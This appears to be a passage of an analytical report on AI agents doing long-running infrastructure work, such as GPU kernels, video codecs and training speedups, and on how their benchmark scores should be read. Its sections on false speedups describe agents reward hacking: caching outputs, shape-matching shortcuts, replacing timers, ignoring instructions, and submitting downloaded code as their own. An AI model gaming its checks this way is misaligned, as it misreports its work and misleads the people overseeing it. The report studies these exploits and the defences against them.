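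Astra's early lead was small, though. One place on one task is worth 0.8 points, so a lead of 4.8 points is six places across 25 tasks. With only one run per model and task, chance could easily produce that. The final gap is 20 places, which is much harder to attribute to chance. So there is good evidence that Opus 5.5 pulled ahead with time, but only weak evidence that Astra is better at short runs. On two tasks, the model that led with a quarter of the time left still didn't win.

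### How much the second half added

In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score during the second half. Most gains were small. Among runs that already had a score at halfway, the median gain was 3.05%, and 33 runs gained more than 10%. Some of the smallest gains may be timing noise, since a lucky measurement can raise a run's best score, which never falls.

A 3% gain can still be valuable. If another half day of the agent's work made everything on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs run 3% faster, the owner would gain the equivalent of 3,000 more GPUs. Speeding up a single kernel by 3% would help far less, because that kernel accounts for only part of the total running time (Amdahl's law).

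Agents also recovered from long periods without progress. In 51 runs, an agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the run without one, and in 29 of those the new score was more than 1% higher than the previous best. On a video task, Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at 6.05 for nearly seven hours and then reached 8.58. A company that stopped its agents after a few hours without progress would save money on most runs but miss some large improvements.

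A big late gain doesn't always mean the agent is good. Qwen's median gain in the second half was 10.81%, compared with about 2.4% for Astra and 2.5% for Opus 5.5, probably because Qwen had left more of the easier improvements undone. Taking more actions didn't always produce a better result either. On one kernel for training mixture-of-experts models, GLM 5.3 Flash took 1,715 actions and Qwen took 884, but Qwen's kernel was 2.5 times as fast.

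### One long run or several short ones

A developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours could start several short runs instead of one long one and keep the best result. *Infrathon* compared the two approaches with Astra and Opus 5.5 on six tasks, two at each level. Each model got one full-length run, two half-length runs and four quarter-length runs.

On operators, the best of four short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's score, so splitting the time did not lower the score. The figure was 96.9% on modules and only 77.3% on whole systems. The long run scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons between a model's long and short runs, including all four on whole systems.

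The difference is consistent with how long agents took to make most of their progress. In the main experiment, system runs reached 90% of their final score after a median of 40.8% of the budget, or nearly ten hours, so a six-hour run would usually end before that point. Operator runs took about three hours to get there, which is how long a quarter-length run lasted.

On all six tasks, Astra did better with one long run than with the best of four short runs, while Opus 5.5 did better with the short runs on three of them. This may be because Opus 5.5's results vary more from run to run, so picking the best of four helps it more. But there were only four comparisons at each level, so the percentages could change a lot with more data.

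A developer can also do all four short runs at once and have the result in a quarter of the time, for the same number of GPU-hours. That makes short runs the obvious choice for a kernel. For a whole system, it might be worth accepting 77% of the score after six hours instead of waiting a day, but a developer who wants the best system has to let an agent build on its own work.

### A better codec for video

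The best example of sustained progress in *Infrathon* is Opus 5.5's work on a codec for video models. The codec compresses a model's KV cache, which can take up a lot of memory, and restores it when the model needs it. Human researchers had designed a codec that made the cache 6.82 times smaller on average. Opus 5.5's made it 19.86 times smaller.

The human codec sorts similar tokens into groups and stores the centre of each group. For each token, it stores only the difference from its group's centre and rounds each number in that difference to one of three values. Opus 5.5 kept the grouping but changed how the codec stores the differences. Its codec rotates them so that most of the variation falls along a few directions, a method called principal component analysis. It then rounds the numbers jointly instead of one at a time, before giving common values shorter codes than rare ones.

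The task's score combines compression with video quality, and the human codec gets 6.82:

| Submission | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | Simple rounding to 4 bits | 5.80 |
| 7th | Principal component analysis and shorter codes for common values | 14.07 |
| 8th | Coarser rounding, chosen with video tests | 17.66 |
| 16th | Joint rounding | 21.90 |
| 22nd | Compressed bookkeeping data, and finer rounding where errors were largest | 28.45 |

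The seventh submission was a quick gain that reached twice the human score. Opus 5.5 then doubled its score again through a series of refinements. Sceptics who doubt that agents keep improving over long runs would not expect this second gain.

The videos were also closer to those made without compression. A standard measure of pixel accuracy improved for all 200 test videos on one video model and for 170 of 200 on the other.

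The compression figure doesn't include the time the codec takes to restore the cache. On LongCat-Video, restoring took 102.4 seconds per video, up from 18.5, because that model restores each compressed cache about 56 times. Faster compression made up for much of this, so generating a whole video took only 1.5% longer. On the other model, HY-WorldPlay, compression and restoration both got faster, and generating a whole video took 14% less time.

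The techniques are well established in image and audio compression. Opus 5.5 combined them, tuned them and checked the results on real videos, which is much of what a good infrastructure engineer does. But this is the only solution that the researchers compare with human work in such detail, so it shows what an agent can do in a day, not what it usually does.

### How long runs go wrong

More time doesn't help an agent that tests the wrong code. On one task, Qwen compared 20 versions of a kernel, but a cache made every trial run the same old version. Qwen found the problem, cleared the cache and repeated the comparison. GLM changed one function and then timed another with the same name. GPT-6.1 Sol's solution to another task passed the public tests, but its code for fetching data early never ran.

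Agents also changed the task they were given. In an attention kernel, DeepSeek and Opus 5.5 both added up numbers before rounding them, although the instructions required them to round first. Their numerical errors were well within the limits of the public tests, so only checking the code against the instructions could catch the change. In this and the other cases the researchers describe, the agents fixed their code or went back to an earlier version after a rejection.

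The third problem was stopping too early. Infrathon's harness tells an agent to continue whenever it tries to finish before its time is up. The researchers picked out three runs in which this paid off:

- GLM raised its score on an attention kernel by 24.8% after it had declared the work complete.
- DeepSeek gained 14.0% on an image-training task by loading data while the model trained.
- Astra gained 7.3% on a kernel for mixture-of-experts models.

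Infrathon measures how far agents get when they aren't allowed to stop. Some of them would have achieved less if left alone. The agents in the shadow evaluations also gave up with plenty of budget left. When there is a score to improve, a developer can easily correct this with an automatic message to keep going. It is less clear that the same message would help on a task without a score.

### Runs of more than a week

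Twenty-four hours is still short for an engineering project. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, some lasting more than a week, with 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The goal was to train a small GPT model to a fixed level of error in as few training steps as possible. This task is closer to research than most infrastructure work is, since the agents mainly improved the optimiser and the training schedule rather than trying to make each step faster.

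The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times and beat the target error by a margin that would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final record | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
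| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3.4 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 days |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. A one-day test would have missed half of its progress. But the returns to extra time shrank, as its pace fell to about 37 steps a day after the first day.

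The order of the models changed here too. Opus 4.8 was behind both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol after a day but finished ahead of them. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because some models got much more time than others. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one only if it looked promising. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal output.

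Nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas, but the ones that kept improving were better at running experiments. A change that fails in one recipe may work in another, so they retested failed changes after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had already dealt with. Kimi K3 removed two earlier improvements after a newer one made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helped together.

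Weaker models often rejected an idea after one try, or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. An agent that discards good ideas this way has fewer left to try as the run goes on, even if it keeps working throughout.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and none matched the human record. Agents can keep refining a system for days, but there is no sign in these runs that extra time leads them to inventions that would make further gains easy again. Prime Intellect tested models older than Opus 5.5, so current ones might do better.

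### What METR's time horizons measure

The most widely cited evidence about long tasks is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long an expert would take on each task and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One simple version of the curve is

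chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take a person, not how long the agent can work. An agent might take one hour or forty to finish a task that takes a person 27 hours. The horizon therefore complements Infrathon's results, which show what agents do with more time.

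METR has had trouble finding tasks that are long enough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that models had nearly saturated the test. METR had also estimated how long a person would take on many of the longest tasks, instead of measuring it.

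The November update added harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in roughly ten months.

### From a long task to a long project

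Suppose a three-month engineering project consists of 18 tasks in a row, each of which takes a person 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance on each. If it can't tell which tasks it has failed, its chance of getting all 18 right is 0.5^18, or about 1 in 260,000. If a perfect test catches every failure at once and the model can try again, it needs two attempts per task on average and finishes the project after about 36. (This assumes that success on each attempt is independent, which is generous to the model, because some tasks may be beyond it however often it tries.)

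So an agent with a given time horizon could be almost certain to fail at a long project or almost certain to succeed, depending on how quickly and reliably it finds its mistakes. Tuning a kernel is close to the favourable case, while a change to a training run that causes trouble only a week later is much closer to the unfavourable one. Someone also has to divide the project into tasks and decide what each should achieve, which METR's task designers do in advance.

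METR has tested models on some work where feedback is slow or unclear. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily train these skills with reinforcement learning, because no program can check the answer quickly. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

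Designing an evaluation takes similar judgement to deciding what a new serving engine should do well. Both require choosing a goal that will still make sense months later, and the engineer may not learn for a long time whether it was the right one.

Data from real work also suggest that benchmark horizons are too optimistic for messy projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain, because Naam converted the METR-style estimates from scores on a capabilities index, and tasks inside a company may differ from METR's. But even if the true ratios were a tenth as large, a model that can reliably do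 a day's work on a benchmark could reliably do only a few hours' work in a company.

METR (2026) made the same distinction between checkable tasks and whole projects when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. METR found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. But METR thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

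## Whether a measured speedup is real and what a score means

An agent on a long run may test hundreds of changes and keep whichever scores best. If the test has a flaw, the search tends to find it, because code that skips the work runs faster than code that does it. Even when a speedup is real, benchmarks use such different rules to turn it into a score that their scores aren't directly comparable.

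### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known false speedup came from Sakana AI, a Japanese startup. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote GPU kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that the company claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

Outside users soon found that some of the kernels were bogus. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code and said the wildly different results of Sakana's own two benchmark runs should have been a warning. Sakana admitted that the system had found ways to cheat the evaluation. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it apologised and said it had closed many of the loopholes. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David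 Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* gives the chief executive's corrected estimate of the speedup as 10% to 100%.

The company's researchers then built a sturdier benchmark, robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and still reports kernels that beat PyTorch, but its summary omits the 100-fold claim.

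*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, from March 2026, compares new kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and moved on to the next fastest whenever a kernel cheated or merely called PyTorch. They had to screen the kernels this way because the most successful cheats rank as the fastest.

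### How false speedups arise

A slow baseline can produce a false speedup without any cheating. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under KernelBench's usual rules, but only 0.88 times under stricter ones. Most of the difference came from one setting, TF32, which lets a GPU's specialised matrix units multiply 32-bit numbers with slightly less precision. On tasks that chain several operations together, turning TF32 on for PyTorch cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88. Stricter correctness tests then lowered the average only to 0.85.

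GPT-5.5 can still write fast kernels. On the same chained tasks with 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch uses the matrix units by default, its kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed. The model got five tries per problem but saw no test results.

The stricter tests caught cheating. One KernelBench task was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the correct output was always identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether its input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned the input unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times.

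Caching can produce even larger measured speedups. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with reported speedups above 1,000 times on a mixture-of-experts kernel. After its first run, such a kernel could return the stored output and still pass the correctness check. Lin and colleagues saw the same trick while building SOL-ExecBench, and flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some agents moved the work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer didn't cover. Others returned an object that did no arithmetic until the checker compared it with the right answer, and some replaced the timing function.

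Reducing numerical precision is harder to classify as cheating. An agent can speed up a 32-bit calculation by doing it in 16 bits and converting the result back, which makes it less accurate. Engineers often make the same trade on purpose. Lin and colleagues allow it if the result stays within tight limits, so whether it counts as cheating depends on how carefully somebody set those limits.

Random variation in timing can also make an agent look successful. In RSIBench-Infra, 26 submissions had no identifiable new optimisation, but seven of them were still measured as faster, which Wu and colleagues couldn't explain. That would be a worrying error rate if the agents had changed nothing, though the reviewers may have missed some changes. Without those seven, the overall share of faster results would fall only slightly, from 66% to 61%.

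### Agents that know they are cheating

Some exploits are deliberate. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* revisits METR's finding that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment. The task most open to cheating was making a fine-tuning script run faster, which is infrastructure work.

Telling an agent not to cheat may not stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints METR's results for different prompts. When one prompt told the model to take no shortcuts because researchers would use its techniques to speed up their own training, it still reward hacked 70% of the time. The models tested were from 2025, but MIRI reports that exploits have since become more complex and often look premeditated. In one study it cites, the model justified the exploit in its written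 reasoning in 72% of cases. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch many of those, but the other 28% would be harder to spot.

Reward hacking is a direct problem for the view that infrastructure skill will accelerate AI development, because that view relies on training agents with automatic checks that are easy to run. During early training on KernelBench's tasks, the agent in *CUDA-L1* (2025) learned to exploit the timer, alter settings such as the batch size, and reuse stored results. If a false speedup is rewarded, training makes the model better at cheating. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats this as a central failure mode of self-improving systems, since the measured score can rise while real performance stays the same or gets worse.

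KernelBench's developers have fixed many loopholes, but *KernelBench v0.1* (Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab) reports that new exploits keep appearing and are often harder to detect. The problem extends beyond kernels. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of agents that work through a command line. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description.

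### What the defences of 2026 miss

Many benchmarks now separate the agent's code from the program that measures it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a complete AI framework, while separate processes time it and check the model's accuracy. Work that a simple timer would miss then either adds to the measured delay or leaves the output wrong, and reusing cached results soon makes the model's answers wrong.

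Isolating the evaluator protects the measurement, but designers still have to measure the right thing. In RSIBench-Infra's speech task, Wu and colleagues use the length of a fixed reference recording, so an agent can't raise throughput by making the model talk longer. Isolation doesn't ensure that the system still does all the required work. Seed Evolving's speech system passed its automatic check even though the agent had removed the repetition penalty.

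**Hidden tests** catch code that works only on familiar inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* tests each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 catches most of the failures, including shortcuts like the one for ReLU. But an agent that knows the four versions could prepare for them, and it might work them out from repeated feedback if it doesn't.

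After both corrections, 453 kernels still seemed to beat PyTorch. Two language models read the code and agreed that six were suspicious, and people confirmed that four of those were cheats. That is less than 1% of the kernels, but this count leaves out any cheat that only one of the models noticed.

**Quality gates** matter most in training, where faster code can quietly change what the model learns. In RSIBench-Infra, a gate rejected Qwen3.8-Max's 1.25-fold speedup of a fine-tuning job after comparing the faster version with the original over 16 batches of 64 examples. The rejection is more believable because Wu and colleagues had checked that their training gates accepted a harmless change and rejected deliberately broken runs, such as one with the wrong learning rate.

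Gates can still be narrow. The speech gate tests whether a listener could understand the words, but not whether the voice resembles the one it should copy. The robot gate compares the model's actions with a reference without checking whether a robot completes its task. For LLaDA2.1-mini, the model with the benchmark's largest speedup, the gate uses only 36 questions. If a model gets about half of them right, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the gate could easily miss a moderate loss of quality.

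**Reviewing models** can catch problems that a numerical test would miss. In *Infrathon*, GPT-6.1 Sol reads every submission before the private tests. In the video-codec task, Opus 5.5 downloaded the human researchers' codec weights from the internet and submitted them as its own. The reviewer rejected the submission, but a test of compression and video quality would probably have accepted it because the codec worked. Opus 5.5 went on to design a much better codec, so it had taken a shortcut on a task it could do.

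But GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the six models in the contest, so it was judging its own work as well as the other models'. Reviewers can also flag legitimate code or miss cheating. Two of the six kernels that both judges flagged in *KernelBench-Verified* were legitimate. Lin and colleagues found submissions that carried compiled machine code disguised as text, which is hard to check by reading the source, so they have people inspect any solution before it becomes a new baseline.

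**Network blocks** would have stopped the download. For Φ-Bench, Ding and colleagues cut off internet access, remove the project's history and watch for attempts to fetch the original code. Their monitor flagged only three requests, all from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to the PyTorch website, and none turned out to be cheating. But a network block can't stop a model from recalling a solution it saw in training.

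Strict rules against cheating can also make a score understate an agent's ability. Ding and colleagues allow only one submission on kernel tasks, partly to prevent caching tricks, but this also stops an honest agent from improving its kernel after seeing the official result. Lin and colleagues ban running work in several GPU streams at once, even though this is a normal way to speed up some programs.

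### One speedup, several scores

Φ-Bench and RSIBench-Infra both reward speed, but on very different scales. On Φ-Bench's performance tasks, Ding and colleagues compare the submission's speedup *s* with the speedup *r* of the human reference solution, both measured from the same baseline:

score = 0, if *s* ≤ *r*

score = the smaller of 1 and ln(*s*/*r*) / ln(*r*), if *s* > *r*

To get full marks, an agent has to reach *r*², improving on the human's version by the same factor as the human improved on the baseline. If the human made the code 1.2 times as fast as the baseline, the agent has to make it at least 1.44 times as fast as the baseline.

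Wu and colleagues use a speed-of-light score, which they take from SOL-ExecBench. If the baseline takes time *T*₀, the submission takes *T*, and the estimated hardware limit is *L*, then

score = (*T*₀ − *L*) / ((*T* − *L*) + (*T*₀ − *L*))

Matching the baseline gives 0.5, reaching the limit gives 1, and a failed submission gets 0.

Suppose a job takes 100 seconds and an agent cuts that to about 75, a 1.33x speedup. If the fastest time the hardware allows is 50 seconds, the speed-of-light score is 50 / (25 + 50), or about 0.67. Under Φ-Bench's rule, the same work scores zero if the human reference also achieved a 1.33x speedup. If the human reference achieved only 1.2x, the work scores ln(1.33/1.2) / ln(1.2), or about 0.56.

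| How the benchmark scores a 1.33-fold speedup | Score |
|---|---|
| Φ-Bench, human reference at 1.33× | 0 |
| Φ-Bench, human reference at 1.2× | 0.56 |
| Φ-Bench, human reference at 1.1× | 1 |
| Speed of light, hardware limit at 10× | 0.58 |
| Speed of light, hardware limit at 2× | 0.67 |
| RSIBench-Infra's count of faster results | Counts as a full success |

On the speed-of-light scale, an agent that returned every system unchanged would average about 0.5, so the models' averages of 0.57 to 0.71 in RSIBench-Infra are only about 0.07 to 0.21 better than doing nothing. A failed task scores zero, so an agent that scored 0.7 on four-fifths of the tasks and failed the rest would average 0.56, only slightly above that baseline. Qwen's fine-tuning submission, for example, would have scored about 0.71 if it had passed its gate.

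A different problem with Φ-Bench's scale is that full marks may be physically impossible. If a human made a program 1.5 times as fast, an agent would have to make it 2.25 times as fast for full marks. If the hardware allows at most 2 times, the best possible score would be about 0.71.

The speed-of-light limit is an estimate, too. For four of their serving tasks, Wu and colleagues had to extrapolate it from part of the workload. The tool behind SOL-ExecBench accounts for the size of the data but not its values, so code that exploits repeated values could legitimately beat the limit. Lin and colleagues treat any result that beats the limit as a reason to check for a bad estimate or cheating. This is sensible because a false 100-fold speedup would often beat the limit as well.

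These rules make the headline results hard to compare. Opus 5's 36.53% on Φ-Bench combines results on pass-or-fail tasks with credit for beating human engineers. GPT-6 Astra's 80% on RSIBench-Infra is the share of systems it made more than 10% faster. An agent that made every system 1.33 times as fast would get 100% by RSIBench-Infra's count. If human engineers had made each system 1.23 times as fast, the same agent would get just under 40% under Φ-Bench's performance rule. So agents of similar skill can score 36% on Φ-Bench and 80% on RSIBench-Infra.

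### Comparing models over time

If a model released next year scored 60% on Φ-Bench, it would probably be better than Opus 5 at infrastructure work, but part of the gain could have causes other than greater skill.

The harness is one of them. Wu and colleagues ran Astra in Codex, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and the other five models in OpenCode, so their table compares combinations of model and harness. Instructions can also matter a lot, as they did for Opus 4.7 on InferenceBench.

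Reasoning effort also affects scores. Ding and colleagues varied it for three models on Φ-Bench's 30 larger tasks. All three did best at the maximum setting, and Kimi K3 gained 14.38% over its lowest setting, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at high effort than at medium. Comparing an old model at its default setting with a new one at its maximum would exaggerate progress.

Models with the same time limit can use very different numbers of tokens. A developer would care about that difference, but the success rate doesn't reflect it. In RSIBench-Infra, Astra and Opus 5.5 had similar success rates, and both usually finished in less than half of the eight hours allowed. But Astra used about 25 million tokens per task and Opus 5.5 about 114 million, including text that the models read repeatedly.

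Chance could explain many of the smaller gaps between models' scores. If RSIBench-Infra's 20 tasks are a random sample of similar work, Astra's 16 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 58% to 92%. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each succeeded on 14 tasks, or 70%, which is well within that range. Ding and colleagues report little variation between runs on Φ-Bench, but repeating runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only ten end-to-end tasks.

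Public benchmarks also become easier as their tasks enter training data. KernelBench has been available since early 2025, and *CUDA-L1* trained directly on its tasks. Ding and colleagues plan to release Φ-Bench, so later models may have seen its problems and solutions. The newer models in InnovationEval had already memorised the method they were asked to invent.

Using such knowledge is not always cheating. If engineers publish a faster way to serve Kimi K3, a later model may reproduce it from its training data and easily beat RSIBench-Infra's old recipe. The speedup would be real, and useful to anyone still using that recipe. But it would be much weaker evidence that the model could find the next improvement itself, an ability that matters more for recursive self-improvement.

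Designers can replace old tasks and baselines, but this changes what a given score means. Lin and colleagues keep their scoring baselines private and may replace them with faster ones, so a 0.7 on a later version could require better kernels than a 0.7 today. *Infrathon*'s rank scores depend on which other models take part, so a model's score would fall if stronger models joined, even if its code stayed the same.

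The safest way to compare old and new models is to run them side by side on unseen tasks, with the same tools and budget. Raw measurements also stay meaningful longer than scores. Wu and colleagues publish the speed of every baseline, such as 26.2 tokens per second for Kimi K3 on 32 GPUs, so anyone with the same chips and workload can compare a later system's speed directly.

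## How much a more efficient stack would speed up AI progress

Forecasters still have to estimate how much sooner a real speedup would bring the next model. Agents that do infrastructure engineering can bring it closer in two ways. They can make the stack more efficient, so the same chips do more training and run more experiments, up to a limit set by the hardware. They can also add labour, by freeing engineers for other research and doing far more engineering than people ever could. The value of this extra labour depends on everything else that research needs.

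### What a one-time gain is worth

GPT-6 Astra's median speedup on RSIBench-Infra, 1.33 times, is a reasonable number to start with. It is probably generous, since a leading developer's own code should be better tuned than an official recipe. Suppose it applied to all of a developer's research computing. The developer would have a third more computing power, which it could also have got by waiting for more chips. If its computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, the gain saves it

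months of waiting = 12 × ln(1.33) / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, the speedup is worth about two and a half months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives three other growth rates that a forecaster might use instead:

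| What is growing | Growth per year | Value of a 1.33-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 2.1 months |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4× | 2.5 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 3.7 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 8.6 months |

The last row roughly describes a developer whose budget has stopped growing and which gains computing power only from better chips. Efficient software is worth more when chips are harder to get, and the leading developers may be in that position fairly soon. Their computing power has grown faster than the world's supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once they hold much of the supply, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

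The gain also comes only once. After the speedup, the developer's computing power grows at the same rate as before, but from a higher starting point. To raise the growth rate from fourfold to fivefold a year, agents would have to make the whole stack 1.25 times as efficient every year, on top of the gains human engineers would have made without them.

Two and a half months of compute growth also amounts to less than two and a half months of AI progress, because better algorithms and data contribute too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Training compute itself grows fivefold a year, so "effective compute" grows about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a 1.33-fold gain equals less than a month of AI progress, or between three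 and six weeks across the 80% interval.

More efficient serving can add to this speedup. OpenAI divided its computing roughly equally between research and serving users in 2025, so about 50 of every 100 chips were serving. If serving became 1.33 times as efficient, 37.5 chips could handle the same users, leaving 62.5 for research. If research software improved by the same factor, those 62.5 chips would do as much as 83 did before. Research computing would rise by a factor of 1.67, equivalent to about 4.4 months of growth at a fourfold rate per year. This assumes that demand stays the same, but cheaper serving would probably lead people to use the models more.

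The extra experiments should also speed up algorithmic progress. By Cotra's square-root formula, running 1.33 times as many experiments makes it about 15% faster. That boost fades as the easy ideas run out.

### How close the software is to the hardware limit

A developer can repeat gains like this only until the software reaches the speed-of-light limit. Wu and colleagues estimated that limit for all 20 tasks in RSIBench-Infra. The four training baselines already run at 36–68% of it:

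| Task | Baseline's share of the limit | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Training: small model learning from a larger one | 68% | 1.5× |
| Training: fine-tuning a 7B model | 66% | 1.5× |
| Training: reinforcement learning, 8B vision model | 61% | 1.6× |
| Training: reinforcement learning, 30B mixture-of-experts model | 36% | 2.7× |
| Serving: LingBot-World, interactive video | 70% | 1.4× |
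| Serving: Qwen3.8 27B on one GPU | 36% | 2.8× |
| Serving: Kimi K3 on 32 GPUs | 13% | 7.7× |
| Serving: GLM-5.2 on 32 Ascend chips | 2% | 51× |

Real software never reaches the limit on training efficiency. Even if agents did reach it, the gain would equal about three to nine months of compute growth, with compute growing fourfold a year. If agents made training 1.25 times as efficient every year, they would reach the limit in two to five years.

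Serving has far more room for improvement, about a factor of five, because the median baseline runs at about 20% of its limit. Some of this room may be hard to use. The limits for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are extrapolations, and GLM-5.2's very low figure probably reflects immature software for that model on Huawei's chips. A company that served GLM-5.2 at 2% of the limit would have a strong reason to improve its performance even without agents.

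Developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which requires many rollouts, may also gain more from faster engines than the fine-tuning task suggests.

### What can raise the limit

The limit applies to a fixed computation on fixed hardware. In RSIBench-Infra, Wu and colleagues hold constant the model's initial weights, the training objective, the batch size and the optimiser's settings. An agent may reorganise how the chips do the computation but may not reduce the amount of it. An agent that found a way to train an equally good model with half as many updates would break the rules, although a developer would value that discovery more than almost any speedup in the benchmark.

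Switching to a smaller number format is the simplest way to raise the limit. All four training tasks use 16-bit arithmetic, and the H20 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A developer that could train in 8 bits without harming the model would roughly double the limit for compute-bound work. New chips also raise the limit. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.

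Model designs such as mixture-of-experts can reduce the amount of arithmetic, and better algorithms and data can reduce it much further. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train.

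Researchers call this second kind of gain software efficiency or algorithmic efficiency. It reduces the training compute a developer needs for a given capability, whereas infrastructure efficiency increases the compute the developer gets from its chips. The distinction matters for forecasts because only infrastructure efficiency is known to be near a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or about 20 to 53 doublings, before reaching its limits. The median serving task in RSIBench-Infra has room for a little over two doublings.

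The upper end of Forethought's range is very speculative. In its podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman doubts one estimate of how far efficiency could go. The estimate extrapolates a scaling law to an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. But even the low end of the range is vastly more than better infrastructure can provide.

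The recent history of AI also suggests that new methods speed up progress more than faster code does. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering, and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived. No plausible improvement in kernels would have caused that increase. Infrastructure probably still helped, since reasoning models generate a great deal of text both in training and in use.

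### When engineering labour becomes abundant

The labour channel doesn't run into the speed-of-light limit, but it has bottlenecks of its own. Economists describe them with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any mix of inputs. A common one for AI research is

*R* = [*a*·*L*^ρ + (1 − *a*)·*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *R* is research output, *L* is research labour by people and AI, *K* is compute for experiments and *a* is the weight on labour. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a developer that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of labour to compute by σ%.

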